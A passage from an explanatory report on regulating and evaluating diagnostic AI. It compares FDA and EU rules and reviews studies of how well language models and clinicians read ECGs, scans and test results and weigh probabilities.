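However, premarket review is also a safeguard, and the rule gives companies a reason to avoid it. For a decision that is not urgent, a company might be able to build either a signal-based system or a reading-based one. The reading-based design may need no submission to FDA, so it will usually be cheaper and quicker to bring to market. The company might choose it even where the signal holds information that clinicians reading the test cannot see. This concern is based on the rules rather than a count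 of products, but a buyer should still ask why a company chose its design.

The rule can discourage a useful check. Suppose the developer of a reading-based system adds a feature that analyzes the ECG waveform and warns the physician when the waveform seems to contradict her reading. That feature could catch the missed ST elevation. But because it analyzes a waveform, it is a device, and the company would have to weigh the benefit to patients against the cost of regulation.

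Advice based on words can also be unreliable. Lotter told Carey that an LLM could make a wrong recommendation that the clinician fails to catch, and that a risk calculator could have a software bug or perform poorly. The abdominal pain program that did worse than doctors in Scotland worked entirely from the doctors' findings.

General-purpose chatbots complicate the rule further. How the statute treats software depends on what the company intends it to do, but a clinician can type a reading into a chatbot whose maker never offered it for diagnosis. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested two popular LLMs that FDA had not authorized for decision support, and both readily gave the kind of advice that would make software a device.

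Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, warn that many tools that probably needed FDA approval under the old policy could now reach clinics without it. They add that an explanation alone does not make advice safe. Researchers also need to learn how much information to give clinicians, and when, since too little may hide a problem and too much may bury the important details or lead to unnecessary tests.

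Regulation can also harm patients by delaying a tool that would have helped them. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb objected to the earlier guidance. He feared that treating advanced AI tools as devices could keep them out of electronic medical records, where they could combine many kinds of data about a patient. The 2026 changes address some of this objection, but not for software that analyzes images or waveforms.

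On balance, the input criterion is a rough way for FDA to decide where to focus its effort, and it is a poor guide to whether a particular product is safe. A hospital should ask a company for the same evidence whether or not its software counts as a device. For a system that works from clinicians' readings of tests, this means results from patients whose data the developers did not use to build it, with ordinary clinicians entering the readings.

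### Europe looks at the purpose

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosing, predicting or treating disease is a medical device, whatever type of input it uses. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) treats typed words as input data, like a scan file or an ECG record. One of its example devices estimates the risk of Down syndrome from the mother's age, blood markers and information from a fetal ultrasound. Another calculates a man's risk of prostate cancer from ultrasound measurements, age and laboratory results. Neither needs to analyze the ultrasound image. Software that only retrieves records by a simple search is not a medical device.

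Rule 11 of the Regulation then assigns the software to a risk class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The remaining software is in class I. A notified body, an independent organization that checks products for the EU market, must assess any device in class IIa or above. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the rule leaves virtually no medical device software in class I. A program that helps doctors diagnose heart attacks could belong in one of the higher classes, whether its input is the waveform or the cardiologist's reading.

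The class also matters under the EU's AI Act, because Article 6(1) makes an AI system high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. Most diagnostic AI therefore counts as high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override the output or stop the system.

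These are tasks for a clinician in the review role, so a company cannot satisfy Article 14 simply by having its software take clinicians' readings as input.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, and on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed separately in the Act's Annex III. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the date for medical devices was previously August 2, 2027, and that lawmakers rejected a plan to exempt these devices from meeting the Act's requirements directly. A system already on the market before the new date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

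Article 14's requirements for medical devices could still change. By August 2, 2027, the European Commission must specify where companies may meet some of the Act's requirements in a more limited form because product law already gives equal protection. Human oversight is among the requirements the Commission may limit.

The amended Act refers to input type in one part, a new annex that sorts machine-learning systems by whether they process structured data, signals and audio, text, or images and video. The European Union uses these categories to record which kinds of AI a notified body is competent to assess. A system's category affects who may examine it but does not exempt it from examination. The annex also has a category for expert systems, which would cover a modern Pathfinder built from a specialist's probabilities.

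A larger change may come from the Commission's proposal of December 16, 2025 to simplify the device rules. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, traces the proposal to an evaluation that found unnecessary costs for companies and delays for patients. A Commission official quoted by RAPS said the new Rule 11 should match a program's class more closely to its clinical risk. Lawyers disagree about the effect. Gleiss Lutz expects class I to become the general rule for diagnostic software, while Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all such software will stay in class IIa or above.

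If Gleiss Lutz is right, many programs would no longer need a notified body. Covington points out that this could also reduce the number that fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules. Programs outside those rules would not be subject to Article 14's duties, even if they interpret the raw result themselves.

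## Testing who reads the test better

A buyer needs an experiment to learn whether software or a clinician reads a particular test more accurately, because the law and the general arguments for each design don't settle that question. Researchers would run the same patients' cases through the same model several times, changing only the input. For the man with chest pain, the model would receive his ECG waveform in one run, the words "ST elevation in V2 and V3" in another, and both in a third. A run with his history alone would show how much the waveform or the words add.

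If the model does better with the clinician's written interpretation than with the waveform, the clinician is the better reader, at least for that model. If it does best with both, each contains something useful that the other lacks, and a system that uses both may be worth its extra cost.

The correct diagnosis must come from a source independent of the clinician's reading, such as surgery, a biopsy or a later test. Otherwise a model that repeats the reading will look accurate. The readings should also come from the kind of clinician who will use the system, because Pathfinder's developers found that a nonspecialist's mistakes could hide a real difference between two programs.

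Many comparisons between AI and clinicians change both the reader and the input. In *Intra-axial primary brain tumor differentiation*, Nakaura, Uetani and colleagues (2025) gave an early 2024 version of GPT-4 a neuroradiologist's written MRI findings for 137 patients whose brain tumors surgeons later identified. GPT-4 ranked the right tumor first in 65.7% of cases, while radiologists who looked at the scans themselves did so in 85.4%. The gap could come from details lost in the written findings or from how GPT-4 weighed those findings. It ranked glioblastoma, the most common tumor, first for nearly every patient who had it, but did not rank lymphoma first for any of the 22 patients who had that. GPT-4 seems to have relied heavily on how common each tumor is, but only testing it on the scans could separate the two explanations.

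### Taking the reading away

The closest thing to the right experiment in a real hospital happened by mistake. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, describe VALID, a study of ten LLMs at a public hospital in Johannesburg, South Africa. Each model received the patient's notes, laboratory results, scans and pictures of the radiologists' reports. The researchers later discovered that these pictures were only 128 by 128 pixels, too small for a person to read. They reran the cases with legible reports, which gave them two sets of answers from seven of the models.

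Panels of two specialists had agreed on diagnoses for 300 patients. A jury of three LLMs compared each model's answer with the panel's and scored it from 1 to 5 on the diagnosis, the list of alternatives, the reasoning and the risk to the patient. The table shows the weighted average of those scores.

| Model | Scans and legible reports | Scans and illegible reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.28 | 2.90 |
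| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.26 | 3.17 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.26 | 3.05 |
| o3 | 3.25 | 3.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| o4-mini | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.90 | 2.91 |

Six of the seven models did better when they could read the radiologist's words, even though they had the scans both times. Bassett and colleagues report an average gain of about 6%. They have no explanation for why Claude 4.1 Opus's score did not change.

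The accident shows what a radiologist's reading adds to a scan, but nobody tested the models on the reading alone. The illegible pages may also have made the models' answers worse, since models given those pages without scans sometimes made up a diagnosis. The specialists who set the standard had read the same reports, so part of the gain may reflect agreement with the radiologist rather than correct diagnosis.

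In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, yes-or-no questions about 3,199 chest X-rays to compare its accuracy with different inputs. It was right 77.3% of the time with the image alone, 91.3% with the radiologist's report alone and 93.1% with both.

The report's advantage is less clear than it looks because the correct answers came from software that extracts findings from those same reports. A model given the report was mostly doing reading comprehension. The questions were also favorable because they were about each case's main finding. When the researchers asked 14 questions about every case, the model was right only 64.8% of the time with both inputs, while a program that always answered "no" would have scored 79.6%.

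A second part of their experiment does not depend on the labels. They kept the question and the report the same but replaced the X-ray with one from another examination, usually of the same patient. The model changed its answer in 21% of trials without the report and in 4% with it. A system that receives both the X-ray and the report may therefore rely almost entirely on the report, which is dangerous when the report is wrong.

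An older model showed a similar pattern on brain scans. Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 image-reading model, on 60 patients' cases, giving it different combinations of MRI images, a short history and a written description of the images. The description helped most, followed by the history. From the images alone, the model made very few correct diagnoses. *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* (Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies, including this one. Six of them compared models given both images and text with models given only one, and in all six the models given both did better.

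The review also shows that this evidence is weak. Karaman and colleagues (2026), for example, tested three general models on preselected image slices from 53 patients, each of whom had one of two types of tumor near the inner ear. Eauchai and colleagues judged most of the 18 studies to be at high risk of bias, and found that the studies comparing unaided models with physicians contradict one another.

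### Where the reading begins

Selecting slices is already part of reading a scan. A CT or MRI scan consists of many slices, and a radiologist who picks out four of them has decided where the abnormality is. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured how much models benefit from images chosen this way. They gave ten models from 2024 and 2025 a patient's history alone, then the history with images a radiologist had chosen. All ten improved, by between 20% and 139%.

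For 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital, the researchers also supplied whole scans as video. All eight models that could handle the full video scored 5% to 31% lower with it than with the chosen images. They did worse despite having more information because the relevant images had not been picked out for them. When a vendor tests software on images from textbooks or case reports, a clinician has therefore already done part of the reading by choosing those images.

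*ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026) tested finding an abnormality separately from dealing with it afterwards. Ten models operated the kind of viewer radiologists use, scrolling through a chest CT and outlining a lung nodule. The models succeeded in 69% to 100% of tasks when a simulated detector supplied the nodule's position, but in only 0% to 25% when they had to find the nodule themselves, even though they still used the viewer's tools competently.

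The simulated detector was always right, so the higher figures are what would be possible with a perfect reader. Maksudov and colleagues conclude that, for now, a specialized network should find the abnormality and a general model should handle the surrounding tasks. A product built this way would resemble the pair of programs that FDA's guidance makes possible.

Even plain labels affect how well models perform. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MedReaMM*, gave models 625 difficult published cases. They removed every finding from the captions, leaving only facts such as the type of scan, the part of the body or the magnification. Models did best with the history, images and captions together. When the researchers attached captions from other patients' images, the models did worse than with no captions. A specification for a signal-based system should therefore list these labels as inputs,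 for the same reason it should list the sample type for potassium.

### How well general models see

The figures for general models go out of date quickly. Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a test from Ashoka University in India, began in September 2025 with 50 hard cases. Radiologists got 83% of them right, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reran the test that November in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). Google's new model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored 51% through its web page and averaged 57% over three runs with more reasoning.

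The second version, from 2026, has 200 cases and scores confidence as well as accuracy. The model rates its certainty from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists.

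The best general models had nearly caught up at naming the disease, but not at identifying which of their answers might be wrong. That second ability matters at least as much for a system that hands uncertain cases to a clinician. The companies behind the leading models have all released newer ones since, so a buyer could probably get better performance today than these scores suggest. The test cases are also much harder than a normal day's work, and a model could do better or worse on ordinary scans.

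A model's score can also depend on how the test marks its answers. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares harrison.ai's specialized X-ray model with general models on a benchmark the company wrote. Claude Opus 4.7 came last on one measure, with 31.9%, possibly because it did not write its answers in the expected report format. Formatting is a poor reason to reject a model, so a buyer should ask to see the answers themselves.

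A model can score well on an image test while making little use of the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models whose weights anyone can download, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They kept each question the same but replaced the X-ray with another patient's, sometimes one that reversed the correct answer.

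The medical model LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about as often when the right answer stayed the same as when it reversed. Four systems did use the image, yet they kept around half of their correct answers after a swap that should have reversed them. On the full set of questions, a language model that received no image beat two of the models that did. It scored 91.8% on one group of questions because it usually answered "yes" and every finding in that group was present.

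Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, so their results are not direct evidence about those. But swapping images takes little work, and a hospital can ask any vendor to do it.

Newer models still have trouble with images that people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), Google researchers wrote 544 questions that are simple for people, based on questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slight variations. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. The questions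 are not medical, but the results suggest that current models still have this weakness.

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO produced very different results in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, and the test results came already interpreted. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft reports that the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

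The form of the test results explains much of the contrast. Maksudov and colleagues list SDBench, the set of simulated cases that Microsoft introduced with MAI-DxO in 2025, as text only. If the software orders a chest scan, it receives a written reading of the scan. Unless Microsoft changed this for the *Science* study, the scores measure how well MAI-DxO chooses tests and reasons from good readings. They are strong evidence for a system that works from readings, but they don't show that the same software could read the scan itself.

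### Networks trained on one kind of test

Software trained on a large archive of a single test can read that test more accurately than chat models. In the chest X-ray experiment by Lotfinia and colleagues, a simple classifier built on an image-only network was the most accurate system on questions about whether a finding was present. Its accuracy averaged 68.5% across patients with and without the finding, compared with between 62% and 68% for the general and medical chat models that used the image.

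The ECG provides the best case for letting software read the signal. In *Detecting structural heart disease from electrocardiograms using AI*, Poterucha, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained a network called EchoNext on more than a million ECGs from patients who had also had an echocardiogram. EchoNext is designed to detect structural heart disease, which includes weak pumping, faulty valves and thickened walls. Cardiologists don't usually expect to find most of these in an ECG.

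The researchers then compared EchoNext with 13 cardiologists on 3,200 ECGs, using the echocardiogram as the correct answer. EchoNext was right 77% of the time and the cardiologists 64%. This is close to the right experiment, because only the reader changed while the patients and ECGs stayed the same, and the echocardiogram was independent of both readers.

The researchers also ran the network on the ECGs of about 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, and it marked some 9% of them as high risk. Around half of those high-risk patients had an echocardiogram within a year, for whatever reason, and nearly three-quarters of those scans showed disease. The share with disease among all the patients marked as high risk is probably lower, because doctors tend to order scans for people they already suspect are ill.

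The randomized EAGLE trial (Yao, Rushlow and colleagues, 2021) avoids that problem because only some primary care teams saw the software's results for low ejection fraction. Within 90 days, clinicians diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients whose teams saw the results and in 1.6% of the rest. Echocardiogram use was only slightly higher in the first group (19.2% of patients, compared with 18.2%), so the software mainly helped clinicians choose whom to scan.

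EAGLE also gives an idea of how common false alarms were. The network flagged 6% of patients. Where clinicians saw the flag, about half of the flagged patients had an echocardiogram and 19.5% received the diagnosis, or roughly two in five of those scanned. The other three in five turned out not to need the scan, which is a small burden when the follow-up is an ultrasound but would be a large one if it were an operation.

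One way to improve those odds is to choose more carefully whose ECG the network reads. Eauchai and colleagues describe TARGET-AI (2026), a system trained on the records of 159,322 patients. One model reviews a patient's medical history, and a second model interprets the ECG only if the history suggests a high risk. The patients whose ECGs are read therefore have a higher pretest probability, so a smaller share of the alarms should be false.

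What a network learns to predict can matter as much as the signal. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4, based on features such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, and one explanation has been that the extra pain comes from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) also trained a network on knee X-rays, but to predict patients' reported pain instead of the radiologists' grade. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black and white patients, and the network's score for 43%. Much of the unexplained pain therefore had a source visible in the X-ray that the standard grade leaves out. The result was similar for patients with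 lower incomes and less education.

Any system that copied the grade or took it as input would miss the same things, which matters because the grade can influence who is offered a knee replacement. The researchers also found that the improvement depended on training on data from a diverse group of patients. Patients report their own pain, so the score doesn't establish which feature of the knee hurts or whether surgery would help.

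### How much readers vary

Any comparison with "the clinician's reading" depends on which clinician is reading, and clinicians vary widely in how accurately they read ECGs. *Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations* (Cook, Oh and Pusic, 2020) combined 78 studies in which people took ECG reading tests. Before any extra training, the median score was 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, 69% for practicing physicians and 75% for cardiologists. These gaps are approximate because the tests differed in difficulty. Still, an ECG system that performs well when cardiologists supply the readings could perform much worse in an emergency department at night.

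A reader may also interpret the same test differently the second time. Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, asked pathologists to diagnose the same breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. Pathologists gave the same diagnosis both times in 92% of cases of invasive cancer and 53% of cases of atypia, where cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous. Two different pathologists agreed on atypia in 43% of cases.

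If pathologists must choose "atypia: present or absent" from a menu, their answer will be close to random for some patients, and the program's output may change with it. The designer could let the pathologist enter a probability, ask for a second reader on that item alone, or leave the item out. Testing readers on a few dozen repeated cases before launch would show which items need such a change.

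Asking readers how sure they are does not reliably solve the problem. In *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*, an article for the Israeli news site ynet, Gueta (2026) describes a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital. Professionals diagnosed difficult X-rays correctly about 37% of the time, yet remained very confident. The models in RadLE 2.0 are also overconfident, so a designer should not assume that either reader will be less confident when it is wrong.

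Most of these experiments use an expert panel as the standard, but panels can be wrong, so a model that disagrees with one has not necessarily made an error. In VALID, the hospital's most senior specialists reviewed the 20 cases in which the models and the first panel disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the first panel when judged against the senior specialists' diagnoses. However, the senior specialists had seen both sets of answers, and little can be concluded about the other 280 cases from 20 chosen for disagreement.

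General-purpose AI models also vary from run to run. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 26, 29.5 and 30 in three RadLE runs on the same 50 cases. An ECG network gives consistent results, so it is easier to test and its errors are easier to reproduce.

### Learning from the equipment

Consistency doesn't help if the network has learned the wrong thing. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that correlates with the disease in its training data but has nothing to do with the patient's body. Equipment settings are a common source of such features, because hospitals don't assign patients to machines at random.

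Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses ECG machines with one filter setting and its clinics use another. In the training data, 80% of patients with heart attacks and 20% of patients without them had their ECGs in the emergency department. A network that only recognized the filter would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, and a likelihood ratio of 4. Its likelihood ratio would fall to 1 in the emergency department, where every tracing has the same filter. The developers might never notice, because their test data would come from the same hospital and contain the same pattern.

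Something very similar happened with hip X-rays. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network on images from one health system. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a randomly chosen hip with a fracture than to one without. Perfect reading would give 100%, and random guessing would give 50%.

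The network scored 78% on ordinary test images. When the researchers matched the two groups for facts about the patients, such as age, it scored 67%. When they also matched for how the hospital had taken the image, including the scanner model, it scored 52%, which means nearly all of its apparent skill had come from things other than the fracture.

A clinician's reading mostly removes this problem, but text has shortcuts too, as shown by the model that scored 91.8% without seeing an X-ray. A program trained on radiologists' reports could also learn one department's habits, such as writing longer reports when its radiologists are worried.

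Testing the system at a different hospital will expose many shortcuts, but not one that works at both hospitals, such as treating the use of a portable X-ray machine as a sign of illness when both use them for the sickest patients. Matching, as Badgeley and colleagues did, is the more direct check. It requires the developer to record the machine, its settings and the department for every test image, and a buyer can ask for accuracy figures broken down by each of these.

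## Giving a test result the right weight

A system can receive a correct reading and still produce a badly wrong probability. In the chest pain example, a positive result on a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity raised the probability of ACS from 10% to 50%. The 50% figure depends on the likelihood ratio and the pretest probability, and in practice estimates of both tend to be too high.

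Suppose the test's specificity is only 80% in ordinary use. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5, the post-test odds fall from 1 to 0.5, and the probability of ACS is 33%. Or suppose the test performs as reported, but the physician starts from 50% because the patient reminds her of someone who nearly died last month. A positive result then raises her estimate to 90%, as in the earlier example. A physician who overestimates both the specificity and the starting probability in this way believes the probability of ACS is 90% when it is 33%.

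Misjudging the probability of disease before the test is a larger error than misjudging the test's accuracy. If a designer looks up reliable accuracy figures but lets the user guess the starting probability, the larger error remains.

### Why published accuracy runs high

Some common study designs make tests look more accurate than they are. Among 1,000 people with chest pain, 100 of whom have ACS, a test with a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 80% finds 90 cases and misses 10. It also gives 180 false alarms and correctly clears 720 people.

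Spectrum bias arises when the people in a study differ from the patients who will have the test. Researchers need a comparison group without ACS, and healthy volunteers are easier to recruit than people whose chest pain has another cause. Volunteers seldom have the inflammation around the heart or thickened heart walls that produce misleading tracings. If half the comparison group are volunteers with no false alarms and half are chest pain patients with a 20% false alarm rate, the overall rate is 10% and the measured specificity is 90%. But an emergency department sees only the chest pain patients, for whom specificity is 80%. Recruiting severe cases similarly inflates sensitivity, because a large heart attack is easier to detect than a small one.

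Verification bias arises when the test result affects how thoroughly doctors check the diagnosis. Patients with a positive result may get an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, while those with a negative result get a phone call a month later. If the calls overlook 6 of the 10 cases the test missed, the study counts those six as correct negatives, and sensitivity appears to be 90/94, or 96%, instead of 90%. The main harm is false reassurance, because a negative result seems to leave a 0.5% risk of disease when the true risk is 1.4%. Some studies leave out patients whose diagnosis nobody checked. Sensitivity then looks too high but specificity looks too low, because most of the excluded patients are healthy and had negative results.

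Incorporation bias occurs when a study uses the test it is evaluating to help decide who is ill. For example, a panel of cardiologists may make each final diagnosis after seeing the whole record, including the result of that test. If a positive result persuades them in half of the 180 false alarms, they record 90 people without ACS as having it, and those 90 count as true positives. Studies of troponin inherently have this problem because the definition of a heart attack requires a raised troponin. The chest X-ray experiment described earlier also had it, because the correct answers came from the same reports that the model received.

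| How the study was done | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Likelihood ratio | ACS after a positive result, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundly | 90% | 80% | 4.5 | 33% |
| Healthy volunteers as half the comparison group | 90% | 90% | 9.0 | 50% |
| Phone follow-up after negative results | 96% | 80% | 4.8 | 35% |
| Panel sees the test result | 95% | 89% | 8.5 | 49% |

In a reading-based system, a test's likelihood ratio depends on who reads the test. A ratio measured with cardiologists will usually be too high for a junior doctor's readings. For every ratio, a developer should record which patients the study included, who read the test and how the researchers confirmed the diagnosis, and a buyer can ask for that record.

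### How clinicians weigh results

Most of the evidence on clinicians comes from written cases. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners, about half of them doctors in training. They read short cases and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published research. The researchers also divided each practitioner's post-test odds by their pretest odds to find the likelihood ratio the practitioner had in effect applied.

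The table gives the practitioners' median answers, with the range supported by evidence in brackets.

| Disease and test | Before the test | Likelihood ratio applied | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 4.8 (2.6) | 95% (46–65%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 44 (13–33) | 50% (3–9%) |
| Cardiac ischemia, exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 21 (2.0–2.7) | 70% (2–11%) |
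| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 9 (9) | 80% (0–8.3%) |

Morgan and colleagues conclude that practitioners overestimated disease by 2 to 10 times, mostly because their starting estimates were too high, though some of the medians exceed that range. The pneumonia case fits this explanation well, because applying the correct ratio to the practitioners' starting estimate of 80% still gives 91%. The stress test case does not fit, because the correct ratio raises their starting estimate of 10% only to about 20%. Most of the rise to 70% therefore came from giving the test too much weight.

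These errors affected what practitioners said they would do. After a positive stress test, 78% would treat the patient for cardiac ischemia, although the evidence put her risk at 11% or less. After a negative chest X-ray, 73% would still prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia.

A paper survey is an artificial setting. The practitioners had no reference material, and many worked in academic hospitals, where serious disease is more common than in the cases they read. One of them remarked that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine." A doctor may treat patients sensibly by following a guideline, without estimating a probability. But if she has to enter a probability into a diagnostic system, her estimate will be like those in the survey.

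Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, adapted the survey for 414 family physicians in Istanbul. The median estimate was higher than the evidence supported in all six scenarios. For cervical cancer after a positive smear test, the median estimate was 50%, but the correct figure was 0.14%. The physicians came closest on COVID-19 after a positive PCR test, where their median estimate was 99% and the correct figure was 95%, perhaps because the health ministry had kept them updated on current figures.

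Ataç and colleagues also attribute the error to physicians' starting estimates, but their pneumonia figures suggest that physicians gave the test too much weight. The physicians' estimates rose from 20% to 85% after a positive X-ray, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 23, while the reference figures, 5% and 6.2%, imply a ratio of only about 1.3. Some of the reference figures are also doubtful. For COVID-19, the study gives a risk of 0.04% after a negative PCR test in someone whose risk was about 50% before it, but no swab test is that good at ruling out an infection.

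An older review, *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015), shows that the problem extends beyond these cases. Most of its 24 studies gave health professionals the necessary figures and asked for a post-test probability. The share who answered correctly ranged from 0% to 61%, and most errors after a positive result were overestimates. In one study of a negative result, 56% of participants raised their estimate.

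Showing clinicians the likelihood ratio does not reliably help. In one of the reviewed studies, only 17% of clinicians could define it, compared with 76% for sensitivity, and studies that supplied ratios had mixed results. Counts of patients worked better in all five studies that tried them, as did pictures of the ratio in the two studies that tested them. A screen that shows "of 100 patients like this one, 33 have ACS" is easier to use than one that shows "LR+ 4.5".

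### How language models weigh the same results

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on the survey's cases, running each one 100 times. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) did the same with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows the median estimates.

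| Case | Evidence before the test | GPT-4 | o1-preview | Evidence after a positive result | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 70% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 3–9% | 8% | 3% |
| Cardiac ischemia | 1–4.4% | 2.5% | 5% | 2–11% | 69% | 11% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 26% | 15% | 0–8.3% | 90% | 90% |

GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians before the test and after a negative result. After a positive result, it did better than they did on breast cancer, no better on pneumonia or ischemia, and worse on urinary infection. The newer model corrected the error on the stress test for ischemia but not the errors on pneumonia or urinary infection. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the final version in *Science*, reports the same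 pattern and notes that clinicians' answers varied far more than either model's. The survey and its correct answers were published in 2021, before both models' training ended, so the good scores may partly reflect memorization.

In the misleading urinary case, a 65-year-old man has foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating, and his culture is positive. The culture shows that there are bacteria in his urine, but not that they are making him ill, and in a man without symptoms they usually are not. Some clinicians noticed this, but GPT-4's answer did not account for it. Rodman and colleagues think the answer followed the diagnosis suggested by the question.

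Another question in the survey tested arithmetic separately from medical knowledge by supplying the numbers. The question was how likely disease is after a positive result if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The clinicians' median answer was 95%. GPT-4 gave the correct answer, 2%, with hardly any variation over 100 runs. It went wrong when it had to supply the numbers itself.

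Other studies also find that models change their estimates too much in response to new information. *Script concordance* questions show a clinician a new fact and ask how much more or less likely it makes a diagnosis. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), McCoy and colleagues found in 2025 that models favored the extreme answers and almost never chose "no change". *Integrating a host biomarker with a large language model* compared GPT-4 with three physicians on lung infections. In nine patients, GPT-4 diagnosed infection more often than the physicians did, and in six of those the only mention of infection was in the chest X-ray report. The sample is small, but overweighting a written reading would matter in a reading-based system.

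*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) found that worsening measurements changed a model's risk estimates more than equally large improvements did. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, intensive care records and asked it to estimate each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. When they made the breathing measurements much worse, the estimate rose by an average of 45 percentage points. When they improved the measurements by the same amount, it fell by 26 points. Part of this gap arose because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, but some of it remained after the researchers allowed for that.

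The order in which a model receives facts can affect its answer, even though it should not affect the probability. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,050 published cases, revealing one fact at a time and letting the model answer or wait after each. Rearranging the early facts changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases. When a model waited for enough evidence in both orders, its probabilities were nearly the same, so much of the problem was the timing of its answers. Letting seven of the models reason for longer made this worse, and they then answered too early in at least 94% of cases. A developer can use a separate program to control when a diagnosis is accepted. Feng and colleagues built one that checks the evidence first, and accuracy rose by 12 to 51 percentage points in the five models they tried.

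Most of these models are small or have since been replaced. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) includes a more recent one, GPT-6 Sol. It gave its answer a probability of at least 90% on 44% of the case descriptions, and all of those answers were right. However, there were only 52 cases, and for some other models in the study, the stated probabilities matched how often the answers were right on exam questions but not on cases. Confidence in an answer is also not the same as the probability of disease after a test. Anyone considering a current model can test it on Morgan's cases in an afternoon, preferably with the details changed so that it cannot recall the answers.

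### ACTMED: choosing the next test

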